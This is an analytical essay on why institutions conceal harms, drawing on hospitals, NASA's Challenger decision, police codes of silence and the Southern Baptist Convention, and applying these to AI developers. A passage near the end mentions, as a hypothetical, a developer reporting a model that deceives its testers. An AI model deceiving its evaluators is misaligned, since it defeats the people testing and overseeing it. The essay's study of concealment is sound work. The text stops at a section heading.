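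A public standard can also have no effect on conduct, as apparently happened in the cycling teams that took a strong stand against doping.

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a firm and used data from more than 1,100 job seekers to separate the effect of social responsibility on who applies from its effect on how people work once hired. They were studying work and pay, but the same approach is a promising way to test whether a mission attracts people who speak up.

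The hospital inquiries suggest it might. Helene Donnelly at Stafford and the consultants at the Countess of Chester objected, though professional training may explain this just as well as any institution's mission. The hospitals lacked managers who acted on the objections. Stephen Bolsin wrote to Bristol's chief executive before any of the excess deaths that the inquiry later estimated.

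## How do hierarchy and loyalty stop reports from travelling?

Staff at Bristol, the BBC, Stafford and the Countess of Chester raised concerns, but the people who could have told the public either didn't hear them or didn't act. In a large organisation, a report usually has to get past several people before it reaches anyone who can disclose the harm.

In the invented hospital with the faulty pump, a nurse who sees an overdose may decide it isn't worth the paperwork. If she does report it, the ward manager may doubt that the pump was to blame, because the patient was already very ill. The head of department may replace the pump and consider the matter closed. The medical director may pass the report on but call the overdose a "dosing discrepancy". The chief executive may fear what the board will say about a second incident that year.

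If each of these five people passes on 80% of what reaches them, the board hears of about 33% (0.8⁵) of the overdoses that nurses see. Nobody in the chain would look especially secretive. Removing two of the levels would raise the share to 51%. With all five levels in place, each person would have to pass on about 98% for the board to hear of 90%.

This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, so a report that has passed three levels still has an 80% chance at the fourth. In practice, some reports are unwelcome to everybody. Suppose that 60 of every 100 reports are routine and always get through, while the other 40 are embarrassing and each person passes on only half of those they receive. The nurses still pass on 80 of the 100, but 61 now reach the board, and only about one of those is embarrassing. The board receives more reports than the simple calculation predicts, but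 hears almost nothing about the harms it most needs to know about.

Independence also matters when several people report the same problem. If three nurses report through separate chains, each with a 33% chance of success, there is a 70% chance that at least one report arrives. If all three report to the same sceptical manager, the extra reports may add very little. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, several consultants took the same concern to the same executives.

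The calculation also counts a softened report as a success. Stafford's lawyers asked a consultant to remove the criticism from a report on a young man's death, and a board given the edited version would have learned little.

### What hospitals record

The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) has measured how much patient harm hospitals record. Its reviewers read the medical records of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They listed the harms they found, then checked whether the hospitals had recorded them in their own systems.

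In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of harms. Staff did not consider another 61% reportable, and the remaining 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported in these cases.

The current figure is better. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, examined harms from October 2018 and estimated that hospitals had missed 49% of them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the inspector general couldn't tell what had happened to another 16%, which leaves about 35% that hospitals definitely captured.

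Some of the improvement since 2012 comes from a wider measure. The earlier study covered only incident reporting systems, while the later one also covered other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals found most of the captured harms by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. The figures are therefore weak evidence that staff have become more willing to speak up.

*Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and described them as known complications or side effects. Staff found another 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, and said only 8% should have been captured. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harms than temporary ones.

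These explanations call for some caution, because hospitals gave them in 2023 for events in 2018, and a hospital is more comfortable saying that something wasn't harm than that a nurse was afraid to report it. Some of the judgements were probably also correct, since the inspector general thought better care could have prevented only 43% of the harms in the original sample. Even so, the answers suggest that much of the information is lost at the bottom of the hierarchy, before any manager could suppress it.

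Hospitals can record a harm without reporting it to anyone outside. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examined the 94 harms in the sample that hospitals had captured. Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, but hospitals reported only five. Two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths, including one in which a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery. With only 15 events, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

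In 2012 the inspector general blamed low reporting to the states mostly on hospitals' failure to identify events, according to *Few adverse events reported to state systems*. That can't explain the ten unreported harms in the newer study, because the hospitals had already recorded them. Maxwell thinks confusion about the rules probably contributed. Some staff wrongly believed an infection didn't meet the criteria, and others couldn't find out whether anyone had reported it.

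### How a warning becomes normal

Staff who call a harm a known complication may be right, or they may have seen it so often that it no longer worries them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 with seven people aboard.

The rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets had caused trouble before the Challenger disaster. Engineers added heat-resistant putty and made other fixes. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

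On the eve of the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, 34 people in three places held a conference call about whether to go ahead (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the cold could be dangerous, but they didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book, attributes the decision to groups keeping what they knew to themselves and to people playing down unwelcome test results or explaining them away. Vaughan spent ten years on the documents and rejected the usual explanation that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly overridden the engineers, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

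A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster (an invented figure), there would still have been a 38% chance that the first 24 flights were all safe. Each landing would have made the engineers' worry look more exaggerated, though the danger had not changed.

In an organisation that has grown used to a problem, everyone in the chain can pass on every report, each marked "acceptable risk", and the people at the top will still not learn that anything is wrong. This differs from a manager withholding a report. At Thiokol, the engineers spoke up and the managers heard them.

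Vaughan's theory is persuasive about Challenger but hard to use in advance. Engineers and doctors have to accept some anomalies, and most of the ones they accept never kill anybody. Vaughan saw a similar decision-making process behind the breakup of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, but two disasters at one agency can't show how often that process ends badly. One practical check is whether people said beforehand what result would change their minds.

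### Keeping quiet

People who recognise a problem may still not mention it. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. They wanted to explain why whole workforces, and not just timid individuals, keep quiet.

*Sounds of Silence*, by Morrison and Milliken, traces employees' silence to their managers. Many managers fear criticism, especially from subordinates. Some also believe that employees are out for themselves, that senior people know best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Such managers don't ask for bad news and get annoyed when they hear it. Many layers of hierarchy make this worse, because the people at the top rarely meet the people at the bottom and so trust them less.

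Employees then talk to each other about what they have seen. If someone criticises a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the criticism cost her the job, whether or not it did. As the story spreads, speaking up can start to seem more dangerous than it is, and managers may take the resulting silence for agreement. Shared stories are a serious problem for the independence assumption, because five people who have heard the same one will tend to stop the same reports.

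Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from consulting, finance and other industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Thirty-four had at some time felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, and 26 of those 34 said colleagues knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it too.

The interviewees were volunteers from part-time management classes at one university, and many of the issues were about pay or incompetent colleagues. Only 20% of interviewees mentioned an ethical or fairness issue. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often people would keep quiet about a death.

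The most common reason they gave for staying silent, which 30% mentioned, was fear of getting a label such as "troublemaker". Another 27.5% worried about damaging relationships, 25% thought that speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared retaliation such as losing a job or promotion. Many gave more than one reason. A law against sacking whistleblowers would help with the fear of retaliation, but it can't stop colleagues from resenting someone who speaks up or make managers act on what they hear.

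People who feel they have little power also seem more likely to withhold concerns. Morrison, See and Pan found this in three studies, including a laboratory experiment and a survey of healthcare workers, according to a summary by NYU Stern.

### Why honest colleagues protect dishonest ones

Staying silent can be rational even for someone who has done nothing wrong and dislikes what a colleague is doing. *Black sheep and walls of silence* (Muehlheusser and Roider, 2008) shows this in a model with two players, an honest colleague and a potential offender.

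An offender and an honest colleague can work together or separately in each of two rounds. Both benefit if they work together. The offender then chooses how badly to misbehave, which benefits him and harms the colleague, and the colleague decides whether to report him. Reporting gives the colleague some satisfaction, though less than the harm he suffered, and the offender faces an expected penalty larger than his gain.

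The offender doesn't know how willing his colleague is to report. A conscientious colleague finds reporting easy, while a reluctant one finds it hard and would report only serious misconduct if he had no reputation to consider. Reporting in the first round could therefore show the offender which kind of colleague he has.

Suppose a conscientious junior surgeon gains 10 per round from working with a senior surgeon and 2 from working alone. The senior surgeon gains 5 from working with the junior and 5.5 from working alone, so he will work with the junior only if he expects to get away with misconduct. In the first round, the senior surgeon's misconduct lowers the junior's payoff by 4, and the junior would gain 2 by reporting it.

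| Junior surgeon's choice in round one | Round one | Round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 − 4 + 2 = 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Stay silent | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 2 + 1 = 9 | 15 |

If the junior reports the first offence, the senior surgeon learns that the junior is conscientious and refuses to work with him again. If the junior keeps quiet, the senior surgeon stays unsure about him, continues to work with him and commits a smaller offence in the second round. The junior reports that one because he has no future cooperation left to protect. He still ends up better off than if he had reported the first offence.

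Muehlheusser and Roider prove that when a colleague needs the team but the offender does not, any first round in which the two work together involves misconduct that the colleague does not report, whether or not he is conscientious. This holds even if most people in the profession are conscientious, provided the offender is unsure enough about his colleague to keep working with him. If the offender also needs the team, and draws sensible conclusions from an unexpected report, his colleague would report any misconduct and he commits none. Junior staff who depend on senior colleagues are therefore in an especially bad position to report them.

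The model's main assumption is that the honest colleague would rather put up with the worst possible misconduct than leave the team. This probably fits a trainee who needs a reference better than a consultant with other job offers. Another assumption is that the offender is still around to punish the reporter. If a report gets him sacked, the argument works only if other colleagues saw who reported him and would shun that person. Patients aren't players in the model, and harm to them counts only as far as the honest colleague minds it.

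Anonymous reporting should help, because an offender can't trace the report to a colleague. On a small ward, though, he may be able to guess who wrote it.

*Why Do Good Cops Defend Bad Cops?* (Benoit and Dubra, 2004) considers a different motive, the fear of a false accusation. In its model, as Muehlheusser and Roider describe it, a police union can either tell a court honestly what it knows or defend every officer. If it defends everyone, the court learns nothing from the union and has to rely more on its general opinion of the police. When that opinion is favourable, even fairly well-behaved officers may prefer the blanket defence, because it makes a court less likely to punish them by mistake. By the same logic, priests or doctors would gain more from defending one another while the public still thinks well of them.

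In an anonymous American survey of police officers that Muehlheusser and Roider cite, 79% said they knew of a code of silence, and 46% said they had witnessed misconduct and concealed it. The reason they gave most often was fear of ostracism, which fits the two-player model better than fear of a mistaken conviction does.

### Retaliation and psychological safety

Techdirt's *The Bad Apples Control The Bunch* (2021) quotes a *USA Today* investigation of more than 300 cases in which police officers had spoken out against alleged misconduct over the previous decade. One of those officers, Javier Esqueda, a sergeant in Joliet, Illinois, exposed a video of officers slapping and cursing a man who was dying of a drug overdose. Esqueda faced criminal charges for exposing it, and his union expelled him.

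These cases show that retaliation happens, but not how often, since journalists hear mostly from people who suffered it. Even good records would miss some retaliation. Muehlheusser and Roider describe Richard Krupp, a whistleblower in California's prison service who stopped going to promotion interviews after finding defendants from his own case on the panel. Dismissal statistics would not include him, but his colleagues may well have noticed what happened. Some of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others.

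Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes or raise concerns without being humiliated or punished. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had recorded more. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, and the result doesn't mean a high error count is always a good sign.

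A ward's recorded errors can rise even as it becomes safer. Suppose a ward makes 100 errors in a year and its staff report 30% of them. A new manager stops blaming staff who admit errors. The next year the ward makes 80 errors and staff report 60%. Recorded errors rise from 30 to 48, although actual errors have fallen by a fifth. A chief executive who rewards low error counts would penalise the new manager, and other managers would notice.

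## Does legal exposure discourage or encourage disclosure?

When a hospital ward records more of its errors, patients' lawyers can request more records, so fear of lawsuits and fines might discourage the hospital from disclosing harms. But if hiding a harm can also lead to expensive lawsuits or fines, the same fear might encourage disclosure.

### The price of silence

The clinic director's calculation about donations follows a simple rule. An institution that considers only its own losses will disclose a harm if the loss from disclosure is smaller than the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss from exposure. If the loss from disclosure is 40, and silence carries a 0.3 chance of exposure with a loss of 100, the average loss from silence is 30, so the institution keeps quiet.

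| | Cost of disclosing | Chance of exposure | Cost if found out | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Silence |
| Exposure becomes more likely | 40 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | Disclosure |
| Penalty for hiding doubles | 40 | 0.3 | 200 | 60 | Disclosure |
| Every cost doubles | 80 | 0.3 | 200 | 60 | Silence |

Either a higher chance of exposure or a heavier penalty for hiding a harm is enough to change an institution's decision about whether to disclose it. Doubling every loss doesn't change the decision, as with the clinic's donors, so a legislature that only raises the damages for a harm may leave institutions as secretive as before.

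Reducing the penalty for those who disclose also encourages disclosure. In Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), a wrongdoer who confesses pays a fixed sanction, *r*. One who keeps quiet has a probability *p* of being caught by an inspector and paying a larger sanction, *s*. A wrongdoer confesses if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. If the chance of being caught is 0.3 and the sanction for those caught is 100, the sanction for confessing must be 30 or less. A 10% discount would only reduce it to 90, so nobody would confess.

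A 70% discount on a fine of 100 doesn't make the offence more attractive, because the wrongdoer expects to pay 30 whether he confesses or not. Confessions also save the regulator work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms have polluted a river, and the regulator inspects 30% of the firms that haven't confessed. It makes 300 inspections if no firm confesses and 240 if all 200 polluters do.

The model assumes that the regulator sets every penalty that follows a confession. But a hospital that confesses may also face a lawsuit from the patient and bad press, neither of which a regulator can reduce. The model also assumes that the wrongdoer knows what he did. A large institution often doesn't know what it did, and the law can discourage it from finding out.

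### Paying for having looked

American companies are generally liable for offences that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the company had forbidden them. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) shows how this rule can punish a company for monitoring its staff.

In their example, five employees of an unmonitored firm break the law, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offence, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If the firm monitors its staff, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so it expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring cuts wrongdoing by 40% but raises the firm's expected fines by 50%, before counting the cost of monitoring. Increasing the fine makes monitoring less attractive because it widens the gap between the expected fines with and without monitoring.

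A firm that looks for wrongdoing makes detection more likely because it creates records that prosecutors can demand. Arlen and Kraakman cite the case of the investment firm Princeton Newport, in which prosecutors used the firm's own trading records and its recordings of traders' phone calls.

Monitoring can also reduce a firm's expected fines. In another of their examples, it cuts the offences from five to two and raises the probability of detection to one in three, so expected fines fall by a third. The firm will monitor if that saves more than the monitoring costs. To predict what a particular firm will do, outsiders would have to know how monitoring affects both its offences and the probability of detection, and they rarely know either.

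One remedy is to make a firm liable for failing to monitor, investigate or report, instead of for the offence itself. Arlen and Kraakman prefer a mixture, with high penalties that fall sharply for firms that carry out these duties. Some penalty remains, so these firms still have a reason to prevent offences. Courts then have the difficult task of deciding how much monitoring is enough. In *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark* (2023), Arlen considers the case for stronger duties on company directors to acquire information about misconduct.

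Directors' and managers' interests can differ from the firm's. Suppose disclosing a harm would cost the firm 40, while staying silent carries a 0.5 chance of exposure, which would cost it 100. The expected cost of silence is 50, so the firm would save money by disclosing. But if half of the exposure risk falls after the chief executive retires, the expected cost of silence during her time in office is only 25, less than the cost of disclosing.

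Fear of liability can therefore lengthen the detection lag as well as the notification lag. The hospital with the faulty infusion pump may avoid comparing the pump's logs with patients' records because a patient's lawyer could later obtain the comparison.

### When silence looks like guilt

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a more hopeful result, often called unravelling. If people assume the worst of anyone who stays silent, almost everyone has a reason to speak.

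Suppose five hospitals have caused 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 serious injuries. Patients know these five numbers but not which hospital has which. If all five hospitals keep quiet, patients assume that each has caused the average, 30. The hospital with 10 injuries gains by publishing its figure. The average for the other four is then 35, so the hospitals with 20 and 30 publish too. The average for the last two is 45, so the hospital with 40 also publishes. Patients can then work out that the one silent hospital has caused 50.

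This depends on publication carrying no penalty. If publishing also brings lawsuits that hurt a hospital as much as 12 extra injuries on its record would, the hospitals with 10 and 20 injuries still publish. Patients judge the other three by their average of 40, so the hospital with 30 would do worse by publishing (30 + 12 = 42) and stays silent along with the two worst. As a result, the hospital with 50 looks safer than it is.

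Patients must also know that each hospital has counted its injuries, and be able to check the figures. If some hospitals have never counted, patients can't distinguish them from a hospital that is hiding a bad number. This gives institutions another reason not to count injuries.

Outsiders can draw conclusions from silence only if they expect an announcement, and for most of the harms that public inquiries examined, nobody outside expected one. Patients may notice that one hospital hasn't published its death rates when its neighbours have. But the parents of Joshua Loveday, the toddler who died after heart surgery at Bristol, could infer nothing from the hospital's silence about a staff meeting they had never heard of.

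### The Southern Baptist Convention

The Southern Baptist Convention is a network of more than 47,000 self-governing American churches. An Executive Committee with 86 trustees and a staff of about 30 runs the Convention between annual meetings. In 2021 the churches' representatives voted for an independent investigation of how the committee had handled reports of sexual abuse since 2000. Guidepost Solutions, which conducted the investigation, found in its 2022 *Report of the Independent Investigation* that a few senior staff and outside lawyers had largely controlled the response, and that their main concern was avoiding liability.

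The Convention usually told people who reported abuse that it had no authority over local churches. This was also its legal defence, and staff might have weakened it by acting as if they were responsible. James Guenther, the Convention's outside lawyer, advised staff not to ask for more details about reports of abuse, in case doing so gave the committee a legal duty to act. Arlen and Kraakman describe the same problem, but with the risk of a fine instead of a duty to act.

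In 2004 Christa Brown reported that a minister had abused her when she was 16. Guenther suggested a sympathetic reply that would explain that the Convention did not control churches, without responding to her specific demands. He also told the committee's staff lawyer, Augie Boto, that they had "often worried about a duty to warn". He replied to Brown's lawyer that he had not found the minister's name in the Convention's church statistics. A few months later, Brown found the man working as a children's minister at a Southern Baptist church in Florida.

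Starting in 2007, a member of Boto's staff kept a list of Baptist ministers accused of abuse, mostly from news reports. By the time of the investigation it had 703 names, 409 of them believed to have belonged to Southern Baptist churches at some point. No one told the trustees about the list, and Guidepost found no sign that anyone had used it to check whether the accused were still in ministry. When the list looked relevant to a lawsuit in 2013, Boto reassured the staff member that they were only "stuffing newspaper clippings in a drawer". Guidepost checked the names itself and found nine people who still seemed to be in ministry or connected to it, two of them at Southern Baptist churches.

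The lawyers were not solely to blame for this. In April 2007 Guenther proposed a public database of people with convictions or civil judgments for sexual misconduct. He thought it would be compatible with the churches' independence and recommended immediate action. The committee rejected a database the next year because, it said, the churches were independent. Boto told Guidepost that he had opposed it because the committee would have had to judge who belonged on the list, which risked false accusations and liability. He said he would have supported a database run by an outside body.

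Disclosure carried a real risk of false accusations, which victims' advocates can easily overlook. In 2019 the Convention's president, J.D. Greear, publicly named ten churches accused of mishandling abuse. Outside lawyers warned him that the Convention could be sued for libel, and Boto phoned one of the churches to apologise. That church's music minister later confessed to abuse.

Boto also told Guidepost that the Convention faced only about two abuse lawsuits a year and had defended them successfully. If so, staying silent exposed the Convention to little legal liability. Guidepost criticised leaders for assuming that a lack of lawsuits meant a lack of abuse.

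Liability did encourage one kind of action, training that a church could document. Paige Patterson, the Convention's president until June 2000, told a pastor that he knew of no successful lawsuit against a church that could document some effort to train its children's workers. He suggested a lunch with a one-hour seminar. A duty to take precautions can lead institutions to protect people better, but it can also lead them to do only enough to have a record of it.

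The leaders were concerned about their mission as well as money. In a 2019 email, Boto called the attention to abuse "a satanic scheme to completely distract us from evangelism", an unusually plain expression of mission identity. Because both concerns were present, it is hard to say how the committee would have behaved if nobody could sue it.

According to Religion News Service's *SBC leaders mistreated abuse survivors for decades*, the Southern Baptist Convention's Executive Committee spent more than $13 million over four years on legal fees and other costs related to the investigation. It drained its reserves, cut staff and put its Nashville headquarters up for sale. Another church body might conclude that it should disclose abuse early, or that it should never agree to an investigation.

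### Deny and defend

Patients are more likely to sue when a hospital communicates poorly after an injury, according to *Video-Based Communication Assessment of Physician Error Disclosure Skills by Crowdsourced Laypeople*, a study of how to assess doctors' skill at disclosing errors. But American hospitals traditionally responded to malpractice claims by admitting nothing and fighting in court, on the assumption that candour brings lawsuits. Critics call this approach "deny and defend".

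In the late 1990s some hospitals began telling patients about errors and apologising. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, describe how the University of Michigan and others went further with communication-and-resolution programmes, which also offered compensation without waiting for a lawsuit when an error or a system failure had harmed a patient.

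Kachalia and colleagues compared Michigan's records before and after the change in a 2010 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The rate of total liability costs fell by about 59%, but a before-and-after study of one health system can't show that the programme caused the drop. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years of the study. The safest conclusion is that the health system became much more open without the surge in claims that many hospital lawyers would have predicted.

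In 2018 Kachalia, Sands and colleagues compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted such a programme with similar hospitals that had not, which let them account for any general fall in claims. The rate of new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other outcomes didn't change significantly, and liability got worse at none. This is stronger evidence of causation than the Michigan study, and it shows a smaller benefit. However, the four hospitals had chosen to take part, so they may have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed.

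An earlier study of the same four hospitals (Mello et al., 2017) helps explain why they could afford candour. About 91% of the cases that went through the programme did not qualify for compensation, and the median payment in those that did was $75,000. Only 5% of cases led to a claim or lawsuit. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many patients would have sued if the hospitals had told them less.

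Other reviews are broadly favourable. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* covers five studies of such programmes and of laws that protect apologies. Three of the studies found fewer claims, lower costs and faster handling. Benjamin and Gallagher more cautiously say that hospitals' liability has not worsened dramatically and has sometimes improved significantly.

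If hospital lawyers had estimated the cost of disclosure at 40 when it was 25, they would have recommended silence even though disclosure was cheaper at a 0.3 chance of exposure. The studies suggest that many hospitals made this kind of mistake. But a hospital that tells every injured patient will also pay some who would never have found out. Suppose it injures 100 patients. Under deny and defend, five of them sue and the hospital pays 400 each, or 2,000 in total. Under an open policy, only two sue, but the hospital also pays 30 each to some of the others. The open policy saves money if the hospital compensates fewer than 40 of them and loses money if it compensates more, though it could still be the right policy for patients.

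Some supporters prefer not to base their case on savings. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* that the programmes exist to serve a health system's mission, and that their investigations reveal more about safety because they needn't wait for litigation. They advocate the approach (Boothman led Michigan's programme), but their argument would still hold if claims rose for a year, when a hospital that had adopted the policy only to save money might drop it.

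Despite evidence of savings, the programmes were still the exception in 2017, according to David Mayer of the hospital group MedStar Health, which had started one at ten hospitals in 2014 (*Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*). Benjamin and Gallagher blame the slow progress on fear of litigation, but also on damaged reputations and the dread of facing an upset family. Making lawsuits cheaper would do little to reduce that dread.

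### Laws that protect an apology

Most American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. Many of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened," so a patient may still be able to use an admission of fault, such as "I'm sorry I cut the wrong artery."

Ho and Liu used a national database of malpractice payments to study 36 states that had passed apology laws. Payments were $32,342 (13%) lower in states with an apology law, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review that includes their work.

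*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, *Stanford Law Review*, 2019) reports a much less encouraging result, based on an insurer's records covering most American doctors in one specialty. Apology laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but made little difference for those who did. One explanation is that surgical mistakes are often obvious, while an apology from a non-surgeon may be the patient's first sign that something went wrong.

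The later study is better evidence about the number of lawsuits because the insurer also recorded claims that ended without a payment, which the national database leaves out. However, it covers only one specialty. Both studies have an advantage over the hospital studies, since legislatures passed the laws at different times and individual hospitals could not choose whether to take part. But a law that permits apologies doesn't show how many doctors apologised, or how well. An apology with no explanation or offer of compensation might reveal just enough to make a patient call a lawyer. Michigan's programme offered all three, so its results and the disappointing ones for apology laws could both be right.

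### How lawyers and insurers come to control disclosure

Legal privilege protects a client's confidential discussions with a lawyer about legal advice from forced disclosure. It has a good purpose, because a manager who isn't sure whether to call the police should be able to ask a lawyer frankly. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a court can still ask a nurse what she saw. But it gives an institution a reason to have its lawyers commission the investigation and receive the findings, and the only full account of what went wrong may then be in a lawyer's file.

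In the Southern Baptist investigation, the Executive Committee argued for weeks before voting in October 2021 to waive attorney-client privilege. Guidepost called the waiver integral to a thorough investigation because outside lawyers had been closely involved in handling abuse reports. Without it, the public would probably never have learned that Guenther had advised staff not to ask for details, or that he had proposed a database.

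Some states have extended privilege to encourage companies to look for problems. Arlen and Kraakman report that by the end of 1996 at least 18 American states protected companies' environmental audits in some way. A company that can keep an audit private has less to fear from carrying it out, but also from hiding the result, since outsiders are less likely to find out. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that these privileges did not create the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

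Lawyers also have their own reasons for caution. A lawyer who approves a candid letter to a patient may get blamed if the patient sues, but nobody will blame her if she withholds approval and the patient never learns he could sue. An admission to one victim can also help others who are suing, which is a concern for any institution with several open cases, including AI companies.

Insurers can influence disclosure as much as lawyers do. Liability policies commonly require the policyholder to report a possible claim promptly and to get the insurer's consent before admitting fault or offering money. The consent requirement is reasonable for the insurer, because a hospital could otherwise make admissions or offers at the insurer's expense. But these terms mean the insurer may hear about an injury before the patient does, and a hospital that apologises without permission may put its cover at risk.

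Even a small risk of losing insurance cover can change whether an institution discloses. When the chance of exposure is 0.5, disclosure costs 40 and silence costs 50. If disclosing without the insurer's consent also carries a 5% chance of losing cover worth 400, the expected cost of disclosure rises to 60, and silence is cheaper again. Michigan's health system largely avoided this problem because it insured itself, so its staff could apologise and offer money without asking an outside insurer.

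## Which of these conditions are present in safety-branded AI developers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have most of the six conditions to some degree. They also have features that dioceses and hospitals mostly lacked, such as staff who resign in public and rivals who would profit from a scandal. The ratings in this table are judgements based on evidence up to late 2026.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
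|---|---|---|---|
| Mission identity | Strong | Strong among staff, disputed at the top | Weaker |
| Steep hierarchy | Mixed | Mixed | Little evidence |
| Legal exposure | High | High | High, but small beside its parent's size |
| Control of the evidence | High, with some outside review | High, with some outside review | High |
| Complainants with little standing | Depends on the victim | Depends on the victim | Depends on the victim |
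| Insiders investigate first | Yes | Yes | Probably |

A high rating isn't evidence that a developer is hiding anything, because the inquiries can't show how often these conditions lead to concealment.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

All three developers present their work as good for humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits everyone. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". In May 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and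 nuclear war.

Companies that believe AI could kill everyone usually justify building it by arguing that somebody will build it anyway, so a careful developer should be at the frontier, where it can study the most powerful models and influence laws and industry habits. OpenAI's charter made part of this case, arguing that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough unless the company was also at the cutting edge. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks this reasoning keeps people in their jobs. They see the hazards but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

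If the argument is right, a scandal at a careful developer makes the world less safe, because customers and influence move to a less careful one. The clinic director reasoned the same way, but about far fewer lives. Suppose executives believe that their company's place at the frontier lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that admitting to an incident would reduce their influence by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would mean 800,000 more deaths on average. Almost no single incident could outweigh this, so the calculation would nearly always favour silence.

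Like the clinic director, the executives would have to guess how likely a cover-up was to be discovered and how much damage discovery would do. They would also have to consider that other developers and lawmakers might have learned from the incident and prevented a worse one.

The same mission can also favour disclosure. A developer that reports a model deceiving its testers supports its own message that AI is dangerous and needs careful handling, whereas a bishop who admitted that a priest had abused a child damaged the Church's message.

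No public evidence shows an executive using the frontier argument to hide an incident. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. His complaint was about speed, though someone who accepts the frontier argument as a reason to move fast might more easily accept it as a reason for hiding an incident.

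Money may explain concealment as much as mission does. An executive who kept an incident quiet to protect the company's lead could be thinking of humanity, the share price or both. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of stronger models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month, though the timing doesn't establish a motive. The new version of the policy promised recurring risk reports and outside review in some cases, along with goals that Anthropic called nonbinding. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, notes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the prospectus and claims it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

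At OpenAI, commitment to the mission may be stronger among researchers than among the people who decide what to disclose. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation in which insiders claimed that the charter no longer guided the company. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on catastrophic risks, but the New Yorker reported that the team got about 1% to 2%. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026, however, wrote that its mission had been "central to our lives".

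Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. DeepMind's researchers may feel as strongly as anyone about their mission, but Alphabet's executives have little reason to think that humanity depends on Alphabet's reputation.

### Founders, boards and staff

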